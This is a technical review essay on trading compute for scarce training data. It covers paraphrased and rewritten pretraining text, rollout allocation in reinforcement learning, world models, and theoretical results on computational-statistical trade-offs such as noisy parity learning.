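Paraphrases are much better for the smallest model. But for a 600-million-parameter model, even an unlimited supply of them would help less than adding as much fresh text as the original dataset contains. Paraphrasing works better when text is scarcer, and Qin and colleagues recommend it for models of up to about 600 million parameters with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. They expect it to be ineffective for models above 7 billion parameters or with more than four times the usual amount of text.

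This is hard to reconcile with the large speed-ups that other researchers report, but the experiments used the real text differently. In their paraphrasing runs, Qin and colleagues trained the model on each real document only once, so they tested paraphrases as a replacement for repeats. Yang and colleagues repeated the real text and added synthetic documents, which is what a developer short of text would probably do. Different measures of performance are less likely to explain the gap, because test scores followed loss in the same way in Qin and colleagues' repetition and paraphrasing runs.

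The quality of the rewriter may matter too. Qin and colleagues used a model that had no special training for the task.

### Rewriting what the model has not learned

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) presents SynPro, a method that keeps adapting the rewriter to the model being trained. The rewriter paraphrases real text and also reformats it, for example as questions with answers. Whenever the model being trained stops improving, reinforcement learning updates the rewriter to favour material that model has not yet learned, and the rewriter then processes the real text again.

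A 2-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on 4 billion real tokens did as well as it would have with 21.8 billion fresh tokens. With SynPro, it did as well as it would have with 73.9 billion, after processing only 69.9 billion. By this measure, SynPro cut the real text needed by a factor of 18 without increasing training compute. If a rewriter with about a billion parameters wrote two new versions of every document in each of three rounds, it would add only about 6% to that compute, or 11% including reading the originals, plus the compute to train the rewriter itself.

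That would be a large improvement in both sample and compute efficiency, but the measure is generous. Yu and Xiong calculate equivalent tokens from average scores on nine tests, most of them sets of questions. They also steer the rewriter with FLAN, a collection of tasks with answers, so the synthetic text may prepare a model unusually well for such tests. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, SynPro closed only 42% of the gap between repetition and fresh text. The improvement would therefore probably be much smaller than 18-fold if it were measured by loss on ordinary text.

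### Writing out the reasoning behind a text

Authors leave out most of the thinking behind what they write. A textbook may go from 2x + 5 = 11 to x = 3 in one line, and a model trained on that line has to predict the answer without seeing the subtraction and division. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had a model write out the missing thoughts in mathematical text, then used the expanded text for further training. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, reached 25.4%, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) extended the idea to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and found the largest gains on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

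Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested inserted reasoning on general web text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million real tokens. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model received each document in pieces and generated explanations of how each later part followed from what came before. With 32 explanations per document, loss fell from 3.55 to about 3.34. The ordinary recipe would have needed 1.8 times as much real text to match that, compared with 1.48 times as much to match the result from 32 paraphrases per document.

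Part of the difference comes from how the text is arranged. When Kim and colleagues joined each original document and all its paraphrases into one long document, instead of shuffling them, the saving rose to 1.64-fold. The model could train on these longer documents for five times as many steps before overfitting. Putting the original last worked best. Kim and colleagues suggest that reconstructing a detailed original from simpler paraphrases is a harder and more useful exercise than the reverse.

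### Counting the compute for generation

The formula for the compute per filtered token also works for rewritten text, with one addition:

6N + 2P/(f × M),

where P is now the size of the rewriter, f is the share of its output that the developer keeps, and M is the number of models that train on that output. Reading the originals can double the second term.

Qin and colleagues did not count the compute used to write the paraphrases. This omission matters most for small models, where paraphrasing did best. For a 30-million-parameter model, writing a token takes about 19 times as much compute as training on it.

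For the 30-million-parameter model with 0.6 billion real tokens, by the fitted law, one pass over the text and 16 paraphrases of it is equivalent to training on 8.3 billion fresh tokens, and 32 passes over the real text are equivalent to 7.9 billion. Compute is measured in passes over the real text.

| Method | Training | Writing | Total for one model | Total per model if 20 models share the text |
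|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 passes | 32 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 16 paraphrases | 17 | 302 | 319 | 32 |

Paraphrasing takes about half as much compute as repetition if the compute used to write the paraphrases is excluded, but ten times as much if all of it is attributed to one model. The two methods take equal compute when about 20 models share the paraphrases. A company that wants one small model therefore has to count the compute used for writing, while a research group that trains hundreds of small models on one collection can reasonably ignore it.

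Rewriting adds relatively little compute when the model being trained is large. The same rewriter would add only 7% to the compute for training an 8-billion-parameter model on its output. But Qin and colleagues' law predicts that paraphrases will be useless for models this large.

At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a rewriting model 27 times larger than the model they trained. The next table gives compute estimates based on their settings, in units of one pass of the trained model over the real text.

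| Recipe | Training | Writing | Saving in real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text only | 16 | 0 | None |
| 32 paraphrases, shuffled | 64 | 165 | 1.48× |
| 32 paraphrases, joined | 320 | 165 | 1.64× |
| 32 inserted explanations | 320 | 99 | 1.80× |

Training for 16 passes on 1.8 times as much real text would take about 29 units. The inserted explanations took about 420, roughly 15 times as much. The distilled ensemble from the previous section took about 430 units, including the text it generated, and reached a loss of 3.36 with a model of the same size on the same amount of text. So a developer could have achieved nearly the same result without an outside writer.

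Yu and Xiong counted the rewriter's compute in one of their RePro experiments. Rewriting and training together took four times as much compute as training alone, so they gave that much compute to a model trained only on original pages. The model with rewritten text still did better in all five groups of tests. But the comparison may have favoured rewriting, because the other model's pages were filtered less strictly, which had lowered its scores in shorter runs.

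The easiest way to reduce the compute needed for rewriting is to use a smaller model. An earlier method used a 70-billion-parameter model and took 63,360 H100 GPU-hours to rewrite 72 billion tokens. RePro's 1-billion-parameter rewriter took 727 GPU-hours, including 29 to train it, and its output was better for training.

### Outside data in the rewriter

Most rewriting models are trained on far more text than the models they help to train. If the Llama 3.1 model that Kim and colleagues used as a rewriter was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, like its predecessor Llama 3, its training data was about 75,000 times as large as the 200 million tokens in the experiment. Some of the information about language and the world from that training can pass into the paraphrases and explanations, so that the final model indirectly draws on much more than 200 million tokens of unique text.

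This may not be a problem for a hospital or law firm that wants to get more out of its small collection, since it can use any public model as a rewriter. A leading developer that has already trained on nearly all available text can't benefit from a rewriter's training data in this way, because no rewriter was trained on much more text than the developer's own models.

Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think that their gains do not come only from the writer's knowledge. When they made the student five times larger and kept the same writer, the synthetic text helped more. But the larger student was still much smaller than the writer, and may have been better at absorbing what the writer knew. They also cite an experiment in which Llama 3.1 improved its recall of facts by training on its own paraphrases. This is better evidence, since the model could not learn new facts from itself,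 though its ability to paraphrase came from training on trillions of tokens.

Kim and colleagues also found that synthetic text improves ensembles. With real text alone, even an ensemble of unlimited size would reach a loss no lower than about 3.31. Adding any of the three kinds of rewritten text lowers that limit by at least 0.12. They conclude that rewriting does something different from ensembling. That may be true, but the limit would also fall if the rewritten text added knowledge from outside the real text.

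Yu and Xiong tried to stop SynPro from adding outside facts by rewarding its rewriter for staying faithful to the original text. This training raised the share of reformatted documents that were faithful from 35% to 96%. In a 400-million-parameter model, SynPro closed 79% of the gap to fresh text with the reward and 39% without it. If the benefit came mainly from facts the rewriter had picked up in its own training, giving it more freedom should have helped. But a small rewriter often makes mistakes when it strays from its source, so the test would be more convincing with a stronger one. SynPro also relies on several outside models to start the rewriter and judge its output.

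Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining comes much closer to using only its own data. Its synthesiser learned from the same 10 or 50 billion tokens as the final model, and the only outside help in making the text was the embedding model that chose the pairs. Its accuracy gains are therefore good evidence that rewriting can extract more from a fixed collection of text. The student models that Kim and colleagues trained on their own teachers' output in 2025 also support this.

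Ruan and colleagues also tested a version of their method without a stronger teacher. The model writes the thoughts behind each passage, trains on the passages with those thoughts added, and then writes better thoughts in the next round. Performance improved over successive rounds, and also when the model used more compute to write the thoughts. The model had already been through general pretraining, so this shows that it can learn more from new mathematical text but doesn't show that it could have learned to reason from that text alone.

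It will be difficult to find out how self-contained rewriting scales. Researchers study how ordinary training scales by fitting a scaling law to many small runs. Yang and colleagues could not do this because a small model trained on little text can't write coherent documents. They have results for one model size and two amounts of text.

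## Reinforcement learning and computation per task

In reinforcement learning, a model writes most of its own training text. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scarce external inputs are tasks with checkable answers, human judgements, and interactions with the world, such as a robot's movements. Generating attempts takes only compute. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel calls this a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers use compute to find good attempts and then train the model to predict them.

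The process still needs a lot of human work. Patel points out that a model must already have some chance of succeeding, so developers first train it on worked examples, and that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rubrics. Developers can use compute to get more training signal from each human judgement. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes how OpenAI trained a reward model for InstructGPT on human comparisons of answers, and could then use it to score any number of new attempts.

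Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute per task. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it about 6N, so n attempts of L tokens each take about 8 × N × n × L. For 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens, that is over 4,000 times the compute of pretraining once on a 200-token problem. Generation accounts for only a quarter of these operations, but, as with synthetic text, it leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* that generating attempts takes up most of the compute in this kind of training.

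According to Lambert, reinforcement learning now generally takes more compute than pretraining. Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips and more than 100 million attempts.

### Learning from a group of attempts

A common method for tasks with checkable answers is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The software then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

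advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts include both successes and failures is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows three ways to divide 512 attempts among tasks that the model solves 1% of the time.

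| Tasks | Attempts per task | Chance that a task gives a mixed result | Expected tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 7.7% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 64 | 47% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 512 | 99% | 1.0 |

Making a few attempts at each task yields the most useful tasks for a given amount of compute, provided the developer has plenty of tasks. A developer with few tasks can get more from each by making many attempts, but the returns diminish. Going from 8 to 64 attempts makes a task six times as likely to be useful, while going from 64 to 512 only doubles the chance.

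### More attempts or more tasks

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured how best to divide a budget of attempts, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. The total number of attempts is

problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates.

With a small budget, few attempts per problem and many model updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off. On 6,000 easier mathematics problems, which the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, the best number levelled off at 512, and 2,048 attempts did no better.

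The limit was lower when there were fewer problems. With only 500 problems, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256, and 512 attempts led to overfitting. So extra attempts cannot fully make up for a shortage of problems, much as extra passes cannot fully make up for a shortage of text. But the experiment doesn't show the rate at which attempts can substitute for problems, because the researchers looked for the best score at each budget, not the fewest problems needed to reach a given score.

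Large groups of attempts also help because training on one problem can undo progress on another. At equal compute, larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems. On problems that the model almost never solved at first, however, fewer attempts per problem gave the best average score, because many attempts went to problems that gave no signal. More attempts did help the model solve a wider range of these problems at least once.

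Other work suggests that developers often sample more attempts per task than they need. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a paper called "It Takes Two", which found that two attempts per task matched or beat sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks, reportedly because GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between a better and a worse attempt, which two attempts can supply. This may be compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results, in which training with small groups also improved quickly at first. It stopped improving sooner, however, so the saving may not last through a long run.

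Developers can also divide attempts unevenly among tasks. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) shows that the number of attempts needed for a first correct answer varies widely between questions in two standard mathematics sets. Kim, Yang and colleagues therefore use part of the budget to test each task, then spend the rest on those that give mixed results. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) extends the idea across repeated passes through the tasks, so a task's share of the budget can change as the model improves.

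Discarding uninformative attempts before the update can also save time. In *Learn from the Gap* (2026), a method that does this finished 200 training steps on geometry problems in 8.8 hours, compared with 25.2 hours for GRPO, and reached comparable accuracy. Both methods used the same set of problems, so compute efficiency can still improve in this setting without more tasks.

Task shortages matter most to companies that want to adapt an agent (a model that acts over many steps) to their own work. Amazon Science's *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* reports that reinforcement learning significantly raised success rates for personal assistants and document-search agents, even with relatively little training data. Golatkar's *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training*, which Amazon published in November 2026, offers five lessons on helping agents learn more from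 each training run.

### Reusing old attempts

GRPO usually discards attempts soon after using them, because each update changes the model and old attempts show what an earlier version would have done. *Learn from the Gap* explains that this mismatch arises even within a single training step, because the software splits the step's attempts into several small batches, and by the last batch the model is no longer the one that produced them.

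The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each attempt by

probability under the current model / probability under the model that produced it.

This ratio can become extreme. If the current model gives every token a 1% higher probability, the ratio for a 1,000-token attempt is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Practical methods therefore cap the ratio or calculate it token by token, which makes the correction less exact.

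*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ryabinin, 2026) traces much of the instability to small differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. These differences produce a persistent bias that builds up with every step. Ryabinin derived a term that cancels the bias and tested it on models of 600 million to 30 billion parameters. On outdated attempts, importance sampling worked better with the term than without it. The term makes reusing attempts safer, but the paper does not show how many tasks or interactions reuse can save.

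Old attempts can also train a different model. A run with 500 steps, 128 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task produces about a million scored attempts. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) proposes training a student model on them, using the correct attempts as examples and pairs of correct and incorrect ones as contrasts, so the teacher doesn't have to generate a new set. *PivotRL* (2026) starts from existing records of an agent's work and generates new attempts only at informative points in those records, which saves the compute needed to run every long task from the beginning.

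A text-game experiment suggests that GRPO leaves much of its experience unused. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), GRPO used 448 environment samples on six games and improved the average score only erratically. In the game *Detective*, the model did much better with earlier experience of the game in its context, yet GRPO produced little sustained improvement. The paper proposes letting the model learn from its experience in context and then training it to retain what it learned.

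### A measured frontier for control tasks

The clearest measurement of a trade-off between data and compute in reinforcement learning comes from simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk, rather than from language tasks. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) studied 12 such control tasks using methods that train a network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The network can learn from old experience, so the software stores every interaction and trains on it repeatedly.

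The main setting is σ, the number of training updates per interaction. The data needed to reach a given score follows

D = D_min × [1 + (σ/s)^(−a)],

where D_min is the least data that would suffice with unlimited updates, and s and a are fitted constants. Compute is about

10 × N × B × σ × D,

where B is the batch size. The multiplier is 10 instead of the usual 6 because each update takes extra forward passes. More updates also cause overfitting to the stored experience, and Rybkin and colleagues found that smaller batches counteract it, so compute rises less than in proportion to σ.

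The table applies their fitted constants to two groups of tasks, with one update per interaction as the baseline.

| Updates per interaction | DeepMind Control: data | DeepMind Control: compute | OpenAI Gym: data | OpenAI Gym: compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1× | 100% | 1× |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2× | 73% | 1.2× |
| 4 | 77% | 1.6× | 55% | 1.4× |
| 8 | 72% | 2.2× | 45% | 1.8× |
| No limit | 64% | No limit | 28% | No limit |

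On the Gym tasks, making eight updates per interaction cuts the data needed by more than half and less than doubles the compute. On the DeepMind Control tasks, the same change cuts the data by only 28% and more than doubles the compute, and no number of updates can cut the data by more than 36%. As with repeated text, each further reduction in data takes more compute than the last.

At the other end of the curve, using more data saves little compute. According to the Gym fit, updating once every two interactions would require 44% more data and save only 9% of the compute.

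If a developer can buy both data and compute at fixed prices, the best σ falls as the total budget grows. In the fitted laws, a tenfold larger budget lowers it by a factor of three to four. Better performance then requires more data and more compute, but fewer updates per interaction. Knoche's argument instead concerns the case where the supply of real data cannot keep up.

These networks had only 150,000 to 5 million parameters, and the researchers kept the size fixed within each group of tasks. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) also studies how to divide compute between larger networks and more updates. The constants and the minimum amount of data would not carry over to a language model, which starts with much relevant knowledge and usually learns by a different method.

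### Practising inside a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts what happens after each action. Once an agent has learned one, it can practise on predicted events, so it needs fewer real interactions. Knoche's two main examples are EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) and Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025).

EfficientZero V2 learned to play Atari games from 100,000 real steps per game, or about two hours of play. Before each move, it samples several possible actions, simulates their outcomes with its world model, and gives more simulations to the promising ones. Choosing a move with S simulated steps therefore takes roughly S times the compute of choosing it directly. It also uses its latest model to compute better training targets for stored experience. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, though it did badly in some games where rewards are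 rare and exploration takes a long time.

Dreamer 4 learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside the simulation without any new interaction with the game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds using only recorded data, a task that takes thousands of decisions. It did substantially better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. Only 100 of the hours had to include the players' keyboard and mouse actions for it to learn most of what it could about the effects of actions.

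Knoche argues that language model training lacks a learned model of the environment in which to plan. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks updates the language model from attempts it has actually made. Knoche thinks that adding such a world model could let an agent keep learning from few real interactions, but that each interaction would take far more compute, because the agent would have to update the world model, simulate events, plan and replay experience. Nobody has yet shown a world model general enough for the range of work that language models do.

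As with text, using more compute per interaction does not necessarily increase total compute. Dreamer 4 used a hundredth as much data as the earlier systems, so its total compute would be higher only if it used more than 100 times as much compute per hour of recorded play. These examples are therefore weak evidence that total compute must rise.

Byrnes argues that simulated practice, like rereading text, should count as experience. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the rest "in its head", Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. However, an engineer whose robot breaks after 100 trials has good reason to count only real trials.

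### When running the environment takes less compute

A learned world model would waste compute on much of the work that language agents do. Listing the files in a folder might take a processor a few milliseconds, or about 10⁷ operations. A world model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to predict 1,000 tokens of output, and the prediction might be wrong. Knoche acknowledges that AI companies have concentrated on tasks where running the environment and checking the result takes less compute than predicting them with a model.

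Some environments are slow or expensive to use but easy to copy. Research agents, for example, may make hundreds of web searches in one attempt. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues replaced the live web with a stored collection of pages and a local search engine. This cut search fees during training from $4,548 to $17.52 and the wait per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. Agents trained this way did as well on the live web as agents trained on it. The simulator is ordinary software that uses real pages, so it reduces interactions with the outside world without the heavy computation of a learned model of the environment.

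The case for learned models is stronger where each interaction is slow and no simple copy exists, as with robots or laboratory experiments. One commenter on Knoche's post gave the example of an AI research agent that might have to wait for a large training run to finish before learning whether an idea worked. The same commenter suggested that a world model could save compute by predicting the result of a whole plan instead of every step. Predicting that a program will fail its tests takes a few tokens, while predicting the full log could take thousands. Few existing world models can do this, but a language model may be a good starting point for building one because language can describe events at any level of detail.

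## Whether the trade-off is a matter of principle

Most of the methods described so far save real text by using more compute. That may be a fact about learning, or only about the methods researchers have found. By definition, no method can use less text than one on the Pareto frontier without using more compute. But this doesn't guarantee a trade-off. If a single method needed both the least text and the least compute, the frontier would be one point, and extra compute would save no text. The shape of the frontier and its distance from today's methods are empirical questions.

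*Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer, 2012) defines T(m), for a given learning problem, as the shortest running time of any algorithm that reaches a target error from m examples. No algorithm can reach that error with fewer than some minimum number of examples. As m grows past this minimum, T(m) can stay flat, which means there is no trade-off, or fall, which means extra data allows faster learning.

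### A learner with unlimited compute

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that predicts data using a weighted mixture of every computer program that could have produced it. A program K bits long starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), and programs that predict the data well gain weight. If a K-bit program describes the true source, the mixture gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the source gives it. Because loss is the negative logarithm of probability, the mixture's total loss exceeds the source's by at most K bits, however long the data goes on. For a source that takes a billion bits to describe, that is an average of at most 0.1 bits per token over 10 billion tokens.

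So this learner needs little data unless the source is very complex, as a commenter on Knoche's post pointed out, but it needs infinite compute because some programs never finish and no general test can identify them. Running every 100-bit program just once would take about 10³⁰ runs. This shows that an ideal learner could save data if compute were unlimited, but not how much compute a modest reduction in data requires.

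### Finding three bits out of a hundred

A small puzzle shows how a trade-off can appear and disappear. Each example is a string of 100 random bits with a label. The same three bits determine every label, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find these three bits. The values of any one or two of them don't help predict the label, so a partly correct guess looks no better than a wrong one.

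The obvious method is to test all 161,700 possible triples. A wrong triple predicts each label correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the wrong triples that remain. After 24 examples, the chance that any wrong triple survives is about 1%.

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, takes far fewer steps. Each example gives one equation in 100 unknowns, one for each bit. An unknown is 1 if its bit matters and 0 if it doesn't, and the equation records only whether the sum is odd or even. About 100 examples determine the answer. Klivans and Servedio (2006) note in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning of Decision Lists and Parities* that this method needs about as many examples as there are bits, however few of the bits matter.

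These two methods suggest a trade-off, but Klivans and Servedio also describe a method by Dan Spielman that avoids it. If a, b and c are the relevant bits, then a + b matches c + label in every example. The program lists a + b for all 4,950 pairs and c + label for all 100 single bits, then looks for an entry that appears in both lists. Klivans and Servedio's own method guesses that most of the bits are irrelevant, uses elimination on the rest, and guesses again if the equations have no solution.

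The table gives rough calculations for a 99% chance of success. A step is one combination tested, one list entry or one addition of two equations, so only large differences in the number of steps matter.

| Method | 3 relevant bits: examples | 3 relevant bits: steps | 10 relevant bits: examples | 10 relevant bits: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every combination | 24 | 160,000 | 51 | 17 trillion |
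| Match two lists | 24 | 5,000 | 51 | 150 million |
| Guess, then eliminate | 36 | 40,000 | 77 | 300,000 |
| Eliminate | 107 | 5,000 | 107 | 5,000 |

With three relevant bits, list matching needs as few examples as exhaustive search and about as few steps as elimination, so a better algorithm removes the trade-off. With ten relevant bits, the trade-off remains among these four methods, but the table includes only known algorithms, and an undiscovered one might remove it.

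### When some of the labels are wrong

Now suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. A single wrong label can spoil elimination, and the chance that 100 labels are all correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With 1,000 bits instead of 100, the chance falls to about 1 in 10⁴⁶. List matching also becomes harder, because the right entries now match only approximately. Exhaustive search still works, since the right triple agrees with about 90% of the labels and a wrong one with about half. About 75 examples are enough to tell them apart.

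Researchers have found faster methods than exhaustive search, but none that makes the noisy problem easy. For k relevant bits out of n, the best known algorithm takes about n^(ck) steps, with c below 1, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025). Researchers usually conjecture that the exponent must grow in proportion to k, even with unlimited examples. If that is right, more data would reduce the computation only up to a point.

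The version where any number of bits may matter is also hard. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method is much faster than brute force, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its running time as still far from polynomial.

The main evidence that this problem is hard is that many attempts to solve it quickly have failed. Cryptographers have a strong reason to try. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem's difficulty as a foundational assumption of cryptography. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that most researchers expect the problem to stay hard even if only about one label in √n is wrong.

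### Trade-offs that theorems establish

For some specially built problems, a trade-off follows from standard assumptions about which computations are hard. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) gave the first such result, constructing problems in which fast learning needs more examples than learning with unlimited time, by an arbitrarily large amount. Servedio (2000), in *Computational Sample Complexity and Attribute-Efficient Learning*, found a gap for a much simpler kind of rule, a list of if-then tests. A learner with unlimited time needs only a fixed number of examples, while a fast learner needs almost n, where n is the number of input variables.

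Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem that shows how such a gap arises. The learner must find a secret string of n bits. In the simplest case, every example contains the same scrambled copy of the secret, made by a function that is easy to compute but assumed to be infeasible to reverse. Each example also contains a random selection of positions and the parity of the secret's bits at those positions, which serves as the label.

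One example is enough for a learner that can scramble all 2ⁿ possible strings and see which one matches the scrambled copy. With about n examples, a learner can ignore the scrambled copy and find the secret by elimination. A fast learner that needed very few examples would contradict the assumption that the function is hard to reverse quickly. Suppose n is 1,000 and a fast learner needs only ten examples. A codebreaker who has only the scrambled copy could invent ten selections and guess their labels. All ten guesses would be right about once in 1,000 tries, which is often enough for the codebreaker to use the learner to reverse the function quickly.

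*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) shows the same kind of gap without cryptography. In its learning problem, the examples contain a logic puzzle and pieces of its encoded solution. Under a standard assumption about how hard such puzzles are, learning takes exponential time if the number of examples is below a certain small fraction of n. With a constant factor more examples, it takes roughly n steps. The computing time can therefore jump, rather than rise gradually, as the number of examples falls.

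Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that if computers could quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions they can quickly check (roughly, if RP = NP), then for almost all commonly studied problems a learner could run fast and use close to the minimum number of examples. Blanc and colleagues proved the reverse: if computers can't do this, then for at least one problem of the same broad kind, no learner can do both. Most computer scientists doubt that computers can solve all such puzzles quickly, but nobody has proved that they can't. Whether this kind of trade-off exists therefore depends on one of the main open problems in computer science.

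Proofs of a trade-off are harder to find for problems that arise naturally. *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) gave the first for a natural supervised learning problem. Other apparent trade-offs only reflect the limits of the best known algorithms. One example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is ranking d items from noisy comparisons. Trying every ranking needs about d × log d examples but takes impossibly long, while learning each pair separately is fast but needs about d² examples. A newer algorithm needs about d × (log d)³ examples and finishes in roughly d⁴ steps, which removes most of the apparent trade-off.

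### Gradient descent on the same puzzle

Language models learn by gradient descent, which uses the training data only through averages over many examples. This rules out elimination, which works with individual examples. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, calculated what the parity puzzle costs under this restriction. If the gradients contain small errors, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, training can succeed on every version of the puzzle only if

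parameters × updates × examples > ½ × possible combinations × probability of success.

For 10 relevant bits out of 100, half the number of combinations is about 8.7 trillion. A network with a million parameters and 10,000 updates would therefore need at least about 870 examples to succeed reliably. One with ten times the parameters might need only 87. A developer who accepts success in one run out of ten can reduce the product of parameters, updates and examples tenfold, for instance by using a tenth as many examples.

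A wider network helps because training searches more possibilities in parallel. In Edelman and colleagues' analysis, each hidden unit starts with connections to a few random bits. A unit that starts with the relevant bits can learn the rule from far fewer examples, and a wider network has more such units. Increasing the width from a constant that doesn't depend on n to about n^k units reduces the number of examples needed from about n^(k+1) to roughly n².

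About 200,000 training runs supported this account, with networks of 10 to 100,000 hidden units and datasets of 100 to 1 million examples. Wider networks succeeded with less data and fewer updates. When data was barely sufficient, training took many more updates. Wide networks also tended to do better on small samples of real tabular data, though Edelman and colleagues call those tests preliminary.

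Extra compute doesn't save data in every kind of network. If the hidden units barely change during training, the network needs about n^k examples, no matter how wide it is or how long it trains.

The trade-off among data, width, updates and luck is therefore real for gradient descent. But when the labels are clean, elimination solves the same puzzle with 107 examples and a few thousand steps, so a limit proven for one family of methods can be very far from the limit for all methods.

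### From parity to natural text

No theorem determines the frontier for natural text, and text differs from these puzzles in important ways. In the parity puzzle, the learner gets no sign of progress until it has all the relevant bits. A model trained on text can learn which words are common, then which words go together, then grammar, and its loss falls at each stage because partial knowledge improves its predictions. Some text does contain hard puzzles, such as a large number followed by its prime factors, but a model can be very useful without solving them.

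The examples in these puzzles also arrive at random, much like documents in a training set. A learner that can choose its own examples has a much easier task. Flipping a group of bits changes the label only if the group contains an odd number of relevant ones, so the learner can keep halving the group until it finds one. For three relevant bits, this takes around two dozen questions and almost no computation. The learner can handle noisy labels by repeating each question, if the errors are random each time. Another commenter on Knoche's post says that people can look for the information they lack, and expects that training that let language models do the same would save both data and parameters. But Decatur and colleagues also found problems where the gap remains even if the learner can choose its examples.

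The nearest thing to a law for text comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them (as distance^(−b)) and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer (as length^(−g)). A model can use a distant token only if the correlation is stronger than the sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√U. If b were 1, using a context twice as long would take four times as much text. The avoidable loss should then fall as

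U^(−g/(2b)).

This formula matched the losses of two families of small transformers on generated short stories and on Wikipedia articles. If the exponent is a property of language, better algorithms could reduce the text needed only by a constant factor, though possibly a large one. But the derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well, which Cagnetta and colleagues say depends on the kind of network. It also assumes that the model starts with no knowledge. The formula therefore explains why current models improve at the rate they do, but doesn't rule out a learner that improves faster.

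### The brain as evidence of a better method

If people learn from much less data than language models and also use less compute, then a method far beyond the known frontier already exists. Byrnes (2025) argues for something close to this in *Foom & Doom 1* and guesses that a gaming graphics card would be enough for AGI. That guess is based mainly on estimates of the brain's computation rather than on how little data people need. Byrnes's earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats that computation as an upper bound on what a machine would need. It also argues that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information.

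Estimates of the brain's computation are very uncertain. Byrnes starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose method based on the brain's mechanisms gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Over 18 years, that is about 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The middle of the range is close to Chinchilla's training compute. The top is close to 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than that. So the brain may use far less compute than today's leading models, or about as much.

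A gaming card might also be slow. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, 6 × 10²³ operations would take about 190 years. A commenter on Knoche's post similarly objected that training an adult-level system on one card could take years or decades, even if the system fitted in memory.

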